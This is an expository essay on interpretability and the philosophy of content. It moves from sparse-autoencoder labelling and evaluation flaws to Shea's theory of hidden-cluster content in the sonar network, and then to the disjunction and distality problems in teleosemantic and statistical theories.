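The contribution calculated for each input number depends on the baseline. The invented unit U adds its first two input numbers and ignores the third, and input A is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). With a baseline of zeros, the contributions to U are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so the first number seems to account for nearly all of U's output. With a baseline of 0.5 for each number, the contributions are 0.4, −0.4 and 0, so the second number counts as much as the first, but in the opposite direction. Both calculations are correct, but they compare A with different baselines.

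Attribution also doesn't show which property of each part of the input matters. Sharma and colleagues trained CodeBERT, a model of program code, to recognise programming languages, and used integrated gradients to find the tokens behind each prediction. If "<" contributed heavily, the model could have treated it as a comparison sign or as part of the tag that opens a PHP script. To decide, they checked which cluster the token's activation fell into. Three annotators judged that the most important token alone explained the prediction in 24.3% of cases, and that the cluster supplied a useful explanation in another 37.0%.

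### Labels from a language model

A sparse autoencoder may yield many thousands of directions, far more than people can read through. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to automate both the labelling and the checking. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one version:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record the direction's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
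2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and ask it to explain when the direction is active.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and ten further fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

If *aₜ* is the actual activation on token *t*, *pₜ* is the predicted one, and *ā* and *p̄* are their averages, the score is:

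r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)²)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Tests that need less computation use only yes-or-no predictions. In SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, a language model predicts from the label which held-out passages will activate the direction. The score is the share of correct answers (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). An uninformative label can still score well, because if nine passages in ten are inactive, answering "no" every time scores 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct answers on active passages with the share on inactive ones, so constant "no" answers score 50%. For a cluster, the corresponding test would be to predict from the label which new inputs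 fall inside it.

Even balanced accuracy can mislead when the test items contain hints about the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a test called fuzzing, in which a language model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the label fits them. The passages covered 500 directions in GPT-2 small and came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of autoencoder directions. Neuronpedia had cut each active example to 17 tokens around the peak activation, so the peak was the ninth token in 91.3% of them. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels averaged 0.838.

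Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the program's code. If the marks on inactive examples were in random positions, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. A rule that only counts the marks, and so does not depend on their positions, reached an accuracy of 0.969. The language models showed no sign of relying on the ninth token, but only 16 items per model could have revealed such reliance. The labels may therefore be better than this criticism suggests, but a high score on such items is not evidence for them.

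Chen also tested labels on passages cut at random points, which removes the hint from position. The predictions of a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations of 49 directions when it used the correct labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. The labels clearly contained information about the directions, but a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in activation. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), most of the variation in scores comes from choices in the scoring procedure rather than from what the test is supposed to measure.

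People often approve of automated labels. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, a single expert judged 95.8% of GPT-4o's cluster labels acceptable after the team had improved the prompts. However, an acceptable label may not predict what else will activate the cluster.

### Cases that the label covers but the feature misses

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a systematic reason why a plausible label can fail. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, one direction seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that were correct with the share of S-words that activated it, was 0.81 out of 1. But the direction did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell that word. A second direction, specific to "short", activated instead.

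Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the way autoencoders are trained. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for starting with S and one for the word itself. The autoencoder can reproduce it with two coefficients of 1, which sum to 2. It can also learn a single direction halfway between them and use one coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Training that penalises the sum of the coefficients favours the second solution, in which the coefficient for the "starts with S" direction is zero for "short".

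To measure absorption, the team trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the first letter directly from the layer's activations. They then counted the words that the probe classified correctly but for which a more specific direction had taken over:

absorption rate = absorbed cases / cases the probe classifies correctly

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. The probe's success shows that the layer still carries the information about "short", so the gap is in the autoencoder's description of the layer. An inactive direction therefore does not show that the network failed to register the property.

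Clustering can leave similar gaps when it assigns each point to just one cluster. If the names of baseball players form their own cluster, a neighbouring cluster labelled "athletes" will not contain them. The label would be true of every name in that cluster, but someone relying on it would wrongly predict that baseball players' names belong there too.

Labels can also fail when the same content appears in a different form. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) studied directions in Gemma-3-27B with topic labels that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. In layer 53, the deepest tested, these directions missed 7.3% of English paraphrases but 30.1% of Serbian versions. Serbian can be written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, yet the directions missed 25.6% of the Latin versions and 34.6%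 of the Cyrillic ones. For example, a direction labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every form except Serbian Cyrillic.

Karne selected the directions for their response to English and Russian, which may exaggerate the gap between those languages and Serbian. The selection did not favour either Serbian alphabet, so the difference between the alphabets is stronger evidence that these directions depend on the form of the text as well as its topic. A more general direction may have been active in the missed cases, but Karne did not check this.

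### From shared features to things in the world

When applied to the sonar network, all these methods give results about the 60 energies of an echo. Labeling a cluster "metal objects" would therefore go beyond the evidence, even if the label predicted every activation. The interpreter can connect the cluster to metal only because Gorman and Sejnowski knew which object had returned each echo.

With language models this step is easier to overlook, because the inputs are words and the reader knows what they refer to. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) sorted a language model's activations on news stories into about 400 groups and described one, which includes "Sheffield", "Ramirez" and "Jeter", as baseball players. But these names also appear in reports about baseball, so the group, like Elman's clusters of nouns, might reflect only a pattern of word use.

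Dalvi and colleagues described a BERT cluster as feminine roles. It contained words such as "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "Maid" and "housekeeper". One of the clustered words came from a headline about the "good housekeeping" of welfare staff, which didn't indicate anyone's sex. The team attributed the grouping to associations in BERT's training text. Their evidence supports a claim about how the model groups words, but "feminine roles" also describes the people the words apply to.

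Specht and colleagues used a classification that stays closer to the evidence. Their labelling model classified each cluster by what best explained the grouping: the tokens in the cluster, the tokens that came next, or both. The tokens in the cluster were the best explanation for 93.4% of clusters in Llama and 96.3% in Qwen, and the rest were classified as both. All three categories concern text rather than the things the text is about.

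Automated scoring cannot supply the missing step either. If the labels "baseball players" and "names typical of baseball reports" both fit the same tokens in the test passages, a scorer that applies them correctly will make the same predictions from each, so the correlation *r* will be the same.

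## How is a property of the world assigned to a cluster?

The samples in a cluster usually share several properties, and a label such as "metal" singles out one of them. Shea argues that clusters have contents, starting from a network's success with samples outside its training set. Shea's rule for choosing among the properties is to pick the one that is supposed to explain that success.

### The argument from generalisation

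Shea holds that turning certain inputs into certain outputs is not enough to give a network's hidden states content. He looks at new samples, meaning those whose list of input numbers does not appear in the training set. A different object that produced a list already in the training set would not count as new.

Suppose that a new echo produces an activation inside an old cluster and the network correctly outputs "cylinder". Luck might explain one such success, but it is a poor explanation when the network is right about most of a large test set. The new echo's place in an old cluster explains why it received the same output as the old echoes, but not why that output was correct. Shea argues that the explanation must mention something the new sample shares with the old ones that makes the same output appropriate. Because the pattern of input numbers is new, he concludes that the shared feature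 must be a property of the samples themselves. In his view, the network succeeds because its cluster tracks that property, and to explain the success this way is already to treat the cluster as representing the property.

He requires four conditions before a network's clusters have content:

1. The network correctly classifies some samples whose input codes differ from those in the training set.
2. These samples fall into the same hidden clusters as training samples.
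3. They do so because they share some property with those training samples.
4. That property is relevant to the classification.

Shea leaves the question of how many networks meet these conditions to experiment. The sonar network's test scores show only that it meets the first. Recording the hidden activations that the test echoes produce would show whether it meets the second. It is harder to establish that the echoes fall into a cluster *because* of a shared property, since they may also share properties that did not influence the activations.

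One step in the argument is too quick, because two lists of input numbers can differ in every entry and still share a pattern. In the invented layer with units U and V, a new input of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 gives activations of 1.0 and 0.2, close to the cluster that contains A and B. In all three inputs, the first two numbers, which U adds together, come to about 1. This is a proximal feature, and it fully explains why the new point lands where it does. To explain why the output is also *correct*, we must add that things with this feature are usually of the kind the output stands for. A complete explanation therefore includes both a feature of the input and a property in the world, and the argument does not establish which of them is the cluster's content.

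### The rule

Under Shea's rule, an active cluster represents that the presented sample has a certain property. The property must be:

- common to the samples that produce activations in the cluster;
- distinctive of them, in comparison with the samples in the layer's other clusters;
- causally or constitutively relevant to whether samples have the properties that the outputs represent.

Shea assigns a property to a cluster using only the training samples that the network classified correctly, as he does in his clustering procedure. He looks for a property that the samples in the cluster share, because the network treats them alike, just as it treats alike all the samples that activate the same output unit. The property must also distinguish them from samples in other clusters, because the network treats those as different. Rough shape doesn't distinguish any cluster, because the sonar cylinder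 and the rock had the same rough shape and so the samples in every cluster share it.

A property is constitutively relevant if having it is part of having the output property, as being metal is part of being a metal cylinder. It need not be the output property itself; NETtalk's vowel cluster, for example, was broader than any single speech sound. Shea also cites a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained to answer questions about family relationships. Its hidden layer became sensitive to people's age and nationality, although the training data specified neither. Age limits who can be whose grandparent, though it is not itself a family relationship.

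A cluster's content depends on the other clusters, because the rule requires the properties it represents to be distinctive. Suppose a sonar network has one cluster for a metal cylinder seen end-on and another for the cylinder seen from the side. Being metal doesn't distinguish the two, so the rule would assign contents such as *metal cylinder seen end-on*. If the only other cluster contained rocks, the same region could represent *metal cylinder*. Shea holds that two networks can share a cluster with the same content even if their other clusters differ, but by his own rule this is true only if the other clusters do not change which properties are distinctive.

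The content is the whole claim *this sample is metal*, not just *metal*, because an activation of the cluster can be mistaken, while the word "metal" on its own is neither true nor false. Yet the vehicle has no separate parts for "this sample" and "metal". Shea describes this as feature-placing, in which a system attributes a feature to whatever is present and cannot refer to anything in another way. A feedforward sonar network, for example, could not represent that yesterday's object was metal. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* gives the example of a state with the content *there is a snake on the ground* that has no separate parts for the snake and the ground.

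Townsend (2023) points out that a network computes with particular activations and never with a whole region. If content is supposed to belong to something that has effects, it seems odd to assign it to the region. Townsend proposes that every point in the cluster is a vehicle and that all of them have the same content.

Hidden contents derive from output contents, which the modeller assigns. Gorman and Sejnowski decided that one output unit stood for the cylinder, and they trained the network by that standard. Shea's procedure relies on this decision twice, first to pick out the samples that the network classifies correctly and then to determine which properties are relevant. He accepts that the clusters therefore have no content independent of human interpretation. If it is unclear whether the output unit stands for metal cylinders or for mines, it is equally unclear which of these a hidden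 property has to be relevant to. According to Townsend, Shea's 2007 article presents the rule as describing what a cluster's content is, not as explaining what gives the cluster that content.

### A worked assignment

The following numbers are invented. A sonar network correctly classifies 100 training samples, and 40 of them fall into one cluster. An interpreter considers three properties:

| Property | True of the 40 samples inside | True of the 60 samples outside |
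|---|---|---|
| Metal | 40 | 5 |
| This echo profile | 40 | 2 |
| Recorded on Tuesday | 40 | 55 |

All three properties are common to the cluster. "Recorded on Tuesday" is also true of 92% of the samples outside it, so it is not distinctive. "Metal" is true of only 8% of the samples outside, and "this echo profile" of 3%. Shea sets no threshold for distinctiveness, but any reasonable threshold would admit both. Both also seem relevant to whether the object is a metal cylinder, although that depends on how one reads the relevance clause.

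The echo profile fits slightly better. Azhar, who proposed polytopes as the vehicles, has a formula that measures how much better. As Townsend explains it, each pair of an input class *x* and a region *y* receives the score

P(x, y) × log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

where P(*x*) is the share of samples in the class, P(*y*) is the share in the region, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share in both. The region's content is the class with the highest score. Here the region is the cluster, and "metal" scores 0.40 × log₂[0.40 / (0.45 × 0.40)], or 0.46. The echo profile scores 0.50 and "recorded on Tuesday" 0.03. But Azhar's candidates are the classes that the network has to tell apart. If these are only "metal cylinder" and "rock", the echo profile is not a candidate and the cylinder wins. The formula ranks the properties on a list, but someone has to draw up the list.

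The echo profile fits the cluster better than "metal" by only three samples, and a small change in the cluster's border might reverse that. In Townsend's colour networks with two or three hidden units, the activations crowded towards the edges and corners of the activation space. There may be no wide gap between neighbouring clusters, so the interpreter partly chooses where the border goes. Suppose the interpreter moves it to include three metal samples that lack the echo profile. "Metal" is then true of all 43 samples inside the border and 2 outside, while the echo profile is true of 40 inside and 2 outside, so "metal" fits better.

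A more general reason not to decide by fit alone is that the hidden activations depend entirely on the 60 input numbers. Let E be the property of having any list of input numbers that would produce an activation inside the cluster. By definition, E is true of all the samples inside the cluster and none outside it, so no property of the object can fit better. If fit were the only criterion, the cluster could always be assigned a property of the input, however complicated. Shea can avoid this result only by limiting which properties are candidates.

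### Properties of the samples themselves

Shea's requirement that the shared property belong to "the samples themselves" looks like such a limit. What it excludes depends on what counts as a sample. The sonar data set is a list of echoes. If each echo is a sample, its profile is one of its own properties, while being metal is a property of the object that returned it. If the object is the sample, being metal is one of its own properties, but so is returning an echo with that profile when sound strikes it from a given angle.

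Shea's usage does not exclude proximal features either. He counts the light in the tank photographs among "the wrong properties of the samples".

The requirement does exclude the input code as what a cluster represents. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained networks to classify 627 colour chips, which they encoded in four ways, using 96, 12, 5 or 1 input units. The 96-unit code turned 12 measurements of reflected light into eight-digit binary numbers, so a single input of 0 or 1 meant little without the other seven digits. A network with 96 inputs and one with five have no input patterns in common, but Shea allows that their clusters may have the same contents. Those contents must then be something that both codes preserve. They could be the chip's colour or the spectrum of the light it reflects, and the requirement is compatible with either.

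A literal reading of the relevance clause would exclude the echo profile. Being metal is part of being a metal cylinder, but the profile is an effect of the object's material and shape, together with the angle of the sound. It is neither a part nor a cause of being a metal cylinder. The literal reading would also exclude some contents that seem reasonable. For example, a network that diagnoses an infection from medical records might have a cluster for patients with a fever, which is an effect of infection.

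Shea's explanation of the clause is looser. He asks for properties that are relevant to *judging* whether a sample has the output property and that could be connected with the output property by natural law. The echo of a metal cylinder depends on its material in a lawful way, so the echo profile remains a candidate. On this reading, we need a further argument about what content is to choose *metal* over the echo profile.

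### Errors in the hidden layer

When a cluster misrepresents a new sample, the output is usually wrong too, but not always. Imagine a network that sorts photographs of animals by whether the animal can fly. Suppose that the rule assigns *bird* to one hidden cluster and *flying insect* to another, and that both lead to the output "can fly". Four new photographs fall into the bird cluster:

| Animal in the photograph | Hidden layer: *bird* | Output: *can fly* |
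|---|---|---|
| Robin | correct | correct |
| Penguin | correct | wrong |
| Bat | wrong | correct |
| Platypus | wrong | wrong |

The hidden layer correctly represents the penguin as a bird, but the output is wrong because penguins cannot fly. With the bat, the hidden layer is wrong, but the output happens to be right because bats can fly. Shea allows for lucky results like this one and says that the contents of the clusters do not explain them. A test of the outputs would count the bat as a success, so a network's test score does not measure how often its hidden layer is right. To discover the hidden error, a researcher would have to record the hidden activation and know what the photograph showed.

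Shea describes these errors only for new samples, and his rule has trouble with a bat in the training set. Because the network's output for the bat is correct, his procedure keeps the bat among the samples that define the cluster. Those samples are then no longer all birds, so the rule would have to choose a wider property that includes the bat, such as *flying vertebrate*. Read strictly, the rule implies that a cluster cannot misrepresent any training sample that receives the correct output.

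The error becomes possible again if "common" means true of nearly all the samples, as it does in Azhar's formula. In a made-up case with ten inputs that Townsend describes, a region keeps its content even though one input from the other class falls into it. But under this looser standard, someone has to decide how many exceptions a property can have and still be the content.

### Disjunctive properties

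More artificial properties also fit the bird cluster. If every activation in it leads to "can fly", every sample that defines it can fly, so *bird that can fly* fits as well as *bird*. That content would make the penguin a hidden error, while *bird or bat* would make the bat a correct case. Philosophers call the second difficulty the disjunction problem, after properties formed with "or". If an interpreter may add anything that activates a vehicle to its content, the vehicle can never misrepresent.

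Shea discusses an example in which one cluster contains only red samples and another only blue ones. A mischievous interpreter proposes that the first represents *red or blue or green or yellow* and the second *red or blue or green or purple*. These descriptions differ, and each is true of every sample in its cluster. But the first is also true of every blue sample, so it is not distinctive of the red cluster in the sense used for the sonar example. *Red or yellow* is harder to rule out if the training set contained nothing yellow, because it is then true of every red sample and no blue one, just as *red* is. If a yellow sample later falls into the red cluster, the classification is mistaken if the cluster represents *red* and correct if it represents *red or yellow*, and the training data give no reason to prefer either description.

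Shea excludes such properties by admitting only natural ones, roughly those that can figure in laws of nature. He draws on an argument Nelson Goodman published in 1955. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if no one does and it is blue. All emeralds examined before that date are both green and grue, yet people expect later ones to be green. Goodman called predicates such as "green" projectable, because observed cases support conclusions about unobserved ones. Combining projectable predicates with "or" often produces one that is not projectable. This fits the argument from generalisation, which requires a property that carries over from training samples to new ones.

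Shea does not commit to a single theory of natural properties, but he suggests that Ruth Millikan's account of "substances" would do. Substances are things and kinds that one can learn about from a few encounters, because something real connects the encounters. Samples of a chemical element behave alike because they have the same inner structure. Cats have much in common because they are historically related, and printed copies of Magna Carta do because they all descend from one original. By this standard, *bird* is a better candidate than *bird or bat*, since birds have a common ancestor that bats do not share.

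The restriction to natural properties can sometimes favour a distal property. Shea notes that NETtalk's vowel cluster also correlated with the letters having one of a list of shapes. That property is disjunctive, while *vowel* is a single phonetic category. The sonar case may be similar. If echoes of the cylinder from different angles have no simple pattern in common, "this echo profile" is shorthand for a long list joined by "or", and the restriction would exclude it, along with E. If they all peak in the same frequency bands, the profile is as natural a property as metal. The choice between proximal and distal content would then depend on how varied the inputs are.

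One objection is that Shea's account relies on natural properties, and philosophers disagree about what makes a property natural. Some deny that there are any properties, as opposed to words that apply to many things. Shea replies that everyone who wants to explain induction or causation faces this problem. He can accept any solution that separates predicates suited to causal explanation from the rest, even one that does without properties. This reply is reasonable for *grue*, but it helps less with the choices that interpreters actually face, such as whether an image classifier represents dogs or furry textures, since either might appear in a law.

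The restriction also causes trouble when the modeller's own categories are not natural. Suppose a modeller trains a colour network with one output unit for *red or blue* and another for *green*, and the hidden layer puts the red and blue samples into one cluster. Shea says that disjunctive properties are not candidates for being relevant to an output classification. Unless some natural property unites red and blue and excludes green, his rule gives the cluster no content, although the network classifies the samples as the modeller intended.

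Unfamiliar properties pose a similar practical difficulty. Shea observes that cluster analysis has generally found properties that people understand, such as the distinction between vowels and consonants, and admits that critics may attribute this to researchers looking only for such properties. A cluster might track a lawful regularity that no one has a word for, and an interpreter who tried only familiar labels would conclude that its samples had nothing in common. Shea therefore calls for researchers to apply the rule to many different networks, to check that it works and to see what sorts of contents it assigns.

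## Why should the content be the distal property and not the input pattern?

Shea's rule leaves two candidates for the content of the sonar cluster, the metal cylinder and the echo profile. Philosophers of perception face the same choice in what they call the distality problem. Light travels from a dog to the eye, forms an image on the retina and sets off activity in the brain, and a theory of content has to explain why that activity represents the dog and not the retinal image. The rival contents here are different links in one causal chain, whereas in the disjunction problem the rivals, such as *bird* and *bird or bat*, concern the same object.

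### The chain from object to cluster

In the sonar case, the causal chain runs from the cylinder through the returning sound and the list of 60 numbers to the hidden activation. The activation carries information about every link, but it usually correlates better with the nearer links because less can go wrong between them and the activation.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let M mean that the object is a metal cylinder, P that its echo has a certain simple profile, and B that the cluster is active. Cylinders return the profile 80% of the time and rocks 10% of the time. The cluster is active for 90% of echoes with the profile and 20% of echoes without it, whatever object returned them. The probability of activation given a cylinder is then:

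Pr(B | M) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Given the profile, it is 0.90. The table compares the two candidates on this measure and two others, first when half the objects are cylinders and then when 90% are.

| Measure | Profile (50% cylinders) | Cylinder (50%) | Profile (90% cylinders) | Cylinder (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of activation, given the candidate | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
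| Probability of the candidate, given activation | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Rise in the candidate's probability on activation | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The cylinder is ahead only in the second row, and only because cylinders have become so common. The network is the same in both cases.

### What probabilities alone can settle

The profile's lead in the first and third rows is not an accident of these numbers. Roche and Sober (2021), in *Disjunction and Distality*, prove that it holds for any chain that meets two conditions. Each link must raise the probability of the later ones, and once the nearer link is settled, the farther one must make no further difference to the activation. It follows that:

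Pr(B | M) − Pr(B) = [Pr(P | M) − Pr(P)] / [1 − Pr(P)] × [Pr(B | P) − Pr(B)]

The fraction is less than 1 unless a cylinder guarantees the profile. With equal numbers of cylinders and rocks, it is 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64. The profile raises the probability of activation by 0.385, so the cylinder raises it by 0.64 times that, or 0.245.

Roche and Sober used such results to test theories on which content depends only on a list of possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with the activation. One theory identifies the content with the cause that makes activation most probable, and another with the cause whose probability rises most on activation. Six of the seven basic theories they distinguish can never select an intermediate link, such as the object, over the links on either side of it. On the seventh, the content is the cause that is most probable given the activation, as in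 the second row of the table, and for some probabilities this gives the right answer. But it fails on the disjunction problem, because if plastic drums sometimes activate the cluster too, *cylinder or drum* is always more probable than *cylinder*.

Roche and Sober also formed 240 combinations of the basic theories by joining their conditions with "and" or "or", and none solved both problems. Replacing the measures with the standard correlation coefficient or with mutual information did not help with distality. One measure, which compares squared probabilities, solved both problems but failed a stricter version of the disjunction problem in which both causes make activation more probable. The result therefore covers a large family of theories but not every possible one, and they think the approach deserves more work.

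Even the seventh theory cannot solve the distality problem in an ordinary artificial network. The property E from the discussion of Shea's rule covers every input list that would activate the cluster, so its probability given activation is exactly 1. The theory could select the object over E only if there were noise between input and activation, and brains have plenty of such noise.

### Statistical theories of content

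Two theories that neuroscience inspired rely on measures of this kind. Marius Usher set out the first in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). As Artiga and Sebastián explain in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, an internal state *Rᵢ* represents *Sᵢ* if two conditions hold for every alternative *j*:

P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ)
P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ)

The first condition compares possible causes of one state, and the second compares how well different states indicate one cause. The theory allows for error because a fat cat will sometimes activate a state that dogs activate most reliably. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, counts it as an advantage that such errors are a normal result of noisy processing and need not involve a malfunction.

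For the sonar cluster, the first condition favours the profile, by 0.90 to 0.76. Artiga and Sebastián make the same objection using a brain area that responds to faces. The area's activity probably depends even more closely on earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, than on faces. The theory would then imply that the area represents a state of the thalamus.

In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) defends a similar theory and tries to block this result. On his view, a state refers to the cause on which it depends most strongly, excluding causes that are part of the system's internal computation. This rules out the thalamus but not the light between a dog and the eye. He argues for the dog over the light on three grounds. First, the dog is a simpler candidate than the complicated set of photons that would match the state equally well. Second, a state for dogs also depends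 on their sound, smell and feel. Third, the system uses the state to attribute properties that light cannot have, such as being vicious.

Only the first point helps much with the sonar network, and only if the cylinder's echoes are so varied that "metal cylinder" is the simpler description. The network receives only sound, and its output attributes nothing to the object beyond being a cylinder. Artiga and Sebastián add that excluding internal states rules out too much, because some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body. Eliasmith can still appeal to simplicity and use, and in Eliasmith (2005) content depends partly on how later stages decode a state. But neither simplicity nor use is a measure of statistical dependence, so appealing to them means conceding that something other than statistical dependence must determine which link fixes the content.

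Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. In an example from Artiga and Sebastián, an encounter with either insect has a 60% chance of activating the same state in a predator, and 60% of the insects are droneflies. Droneflies therefore account for 60% of the activations. Yet the predator's avoidance makes sense only if the state represents bees, or something dangerous. Usher's first condition cannot give this result, because bees are no more likely than droneflies to activate the state. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that the state may have the *function* of representing bees even though it correlates at least as well with something else. They also point out that correlation may then play no important part in the theory.

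### Several routes to one object

Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* sets out Fred Dretske's 1986 proposal for how a detector could have a distal function. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with magnetic north. Dretske admits that, because there is only one route from north to the internal state, nothing in principle makes the state about north instead of the magnetic field at the bacterium itself. But suppose that a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and that either is enough to activate the same internal state. On Dretske's proposal, the state is about the snake, which is common to both routes, and not about the visual pattern or the sound, because each can activate the state without the other.

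The routes can all involve the same sense. The argument applies to the sonar network if the echoes from the cylinder's end and side have quite different profiles but fall into one cluster. If each echo has its own cluster, the argument applies only to the output unit that both clusters activate.

Dretske answers the objection that the content might be *the end profile or the side profile* by noting that some animals can learn new signs. If the rat comes to recognise rattlesnakes by smell, the list of patterns that activate the state grows, but the snake remains the same. Only the snake could therefore be a content that stays constant over time. Garson prefers to put the point in terms of function. The rat has a mechanism whose function is to respond to whatever signs the rat learns to use, rather than to a particular list of patterns.

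This reply does not apply to a network with fixed weights, because the set of inputs that activate the cluster cannot change. It might apply while the network is still training, but even then it is unclear what makes a newly recruited sign a mistake. If training attaches the cluster to the echo of a plastic drum, this could be an error, or the content could have widened to include drums. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner finds a general problem of this kind in theories that ground content in a system's past, which have trouble assigning definite contents while also leaving room for misrepresentation.

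### Asymmetric dependence

In the late 1980s, Jerry Fodor developed a proposal that does without functions and relies instead on how the different causes of a state depend on one another. Dogs cause a certain state, and so do foxes seen at a distance, but only because the foxes look like dogs. If dogs did not cause the state, distant foxes would not either, whereas someone could learn to tell foxes from dogs and still respond to dogs. On this account, the state represents dogs because its other causes depend on dogs in this one-sided way.

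Fodor's test gives a good answer to whether the sonar cluster represents cylinders or *cylinders or drums*. A drum activates the cluster only because its echo resembles a cylinder's, and further training could remove the response to drums while keeping the response to cylinders. But when the choice is between cylinders and profiles, the response to cylinders depends on the response to profiles. Cylinders would no longer activate the cluster if the weights changed so that none of the right profiles did, whereas those profiles would still activate it if the water changed so that cylinders returned different echoes. So by Fodor's test, the content is the set of profiles.

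Fodor could answer that people have no fixed set of proximal patterns for dogs. They can recognise a dog by its shape, its bark, its footprints or a neighbour's report, and anything they learn about dogs may add another way. Their response to dogs therefore can't depend on a closed list of patterns. Like Dretske's reply, this works for a learner who can keep gaining new ways to recognise the object, but it does not cover a trained classifier that receives one kind of input.

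### Consumers and producers

Teleosemantic theories explain content through biological function, and they usually take a mechanism's function to be the effect for which natural selection preserved it. In Ruth Millikan and David Papineau's version, the most important mechanism is the consumer, the part of the system that uses the state. The state's content is the condition that explains how the consumer succeeds in performing its function. For example, a frog's snapping mechanism has the function of feeding the frog. The presence of a fly explains why snapping succeeds, whereas a fly-shaped image on the retina without a fly would not get the frog fed, so on this view the state represents the fly and not the image.

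In the sonar case, suppose a ship steers away whenever the "cylinder" unit is active, and engineers kept the system because it avoided mines. The ship stayed safe because it turned away from mines, not because it turned away from echo profiles. The cluster's content is therefore distal, even if most activations are false alarms, as with the predator and the droneflies.

The content is *mine* rather than *metal*, so a plastic mine that activated the cluster would be represented correctly, and an empty metal cylinder would be an error. Usher objects to the same reasoning about the frog. If being a fly matters more than being a dark moving dot because it explains the frog's survival, being a nutrient matters even more, so frogs would not represent flies after all. A frog that could tell flies from mosquitoes but ate both would have two states with the same content. Garson mentions that some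 philosophers accept such contents, taking a toad's response to a worm to mean that there is an edible snack. Accepting them is reasonable for a frog that treats all its food alike, but less satisfactory when an interpreter wants to know what distinguishes two clusters that lead to the same output.

In Gorman and Sejnowski's network, the output units were the hidden layer's only consumer, and the network succeeded when its output matched the label. It was not used to steer a ship. Whether training to match a label gives a network a function of the relevant kind is a further question about its history.

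Karen Neander instead looks at the mechanism that *produces* the state. On her view, a state represents C if a mechanism has the function of producing that state in response to C. For example, certain cells in a toad's midbrain become active when the toad sees a worm, and they represent roughly a small, elongated object moving in the direction of its longest axis. This raises the distality problem again, because the same mechanism also has the function of responding to worm-shaped images on the retina. Neander's solution is that if one candidate carries information about the other but not vice versa, the content is the one that the information is about. The retinal image carries information about the worm but the worm does not carry information about the image, so the content is the worm.

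The echo profile carries information about the metal cylinder that returned it, and not the other way round, so the content is the cylinder. This asymmetry has to come from the direction of causation, with effects carrying information about their causes. It can't come from raising probabilities, because if the profile makes a cylinder more probable, a cylinder also makes the profile more probable.

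Peter Schulte objects that Neander's asymmetry can select a hidden property as the content. Garson reports Schulte's example of an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads evolved to snap at these insects only when the insects are red, because toads need potassium. The red colour carries information about the potassium, so Neander's rule makes *potassium-rich snack* the content. Neander, however, holds that perceptual states represent surface properties such as colour and shape. In the sonar case, if makers give mines a metal casing, being a metal cylinder may carry information about being a mine. Neander could allow hidden properties as contents, but then the content might be *mine*. If she restricts contents to surface properties, even *metal* is doubtful, since what an object is made of is arguably hidden too.

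### Perceptual constancy

Schulte's own solution relies on perceptual constancy, the ability to track a stable property of an object while the sensory input changes. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches, although its image on the retina grows. Schulte keeps Neander's basic framework but adds that only perceptual states produced by a constancy mechanism have distal content. Very different retinal patterns can produce the same such state, so no single pattern is its normal cause.

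He needs two more conditions. The first is that the content must be the most natural, or least disjunctive, of the normal causes, because otherwise a long list of patterns joined by "or" would still qualify. The second is that if several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate of them. This makes the toad's state about a red speck and not a potassium-rich snack.

The sonar network would have a form of constancy if one cluster collected the cylinder's echoes from all angles despite large differences between their profiles. The most natural cause would then lie in the object. Under the immediacy condition, the content might be a property that shapes the echo more directly than the metal does, such as being a hard cylinder that reflects sound strongly. A cluster that responded to only one profile would fail the constancy condition and so have no distal content.

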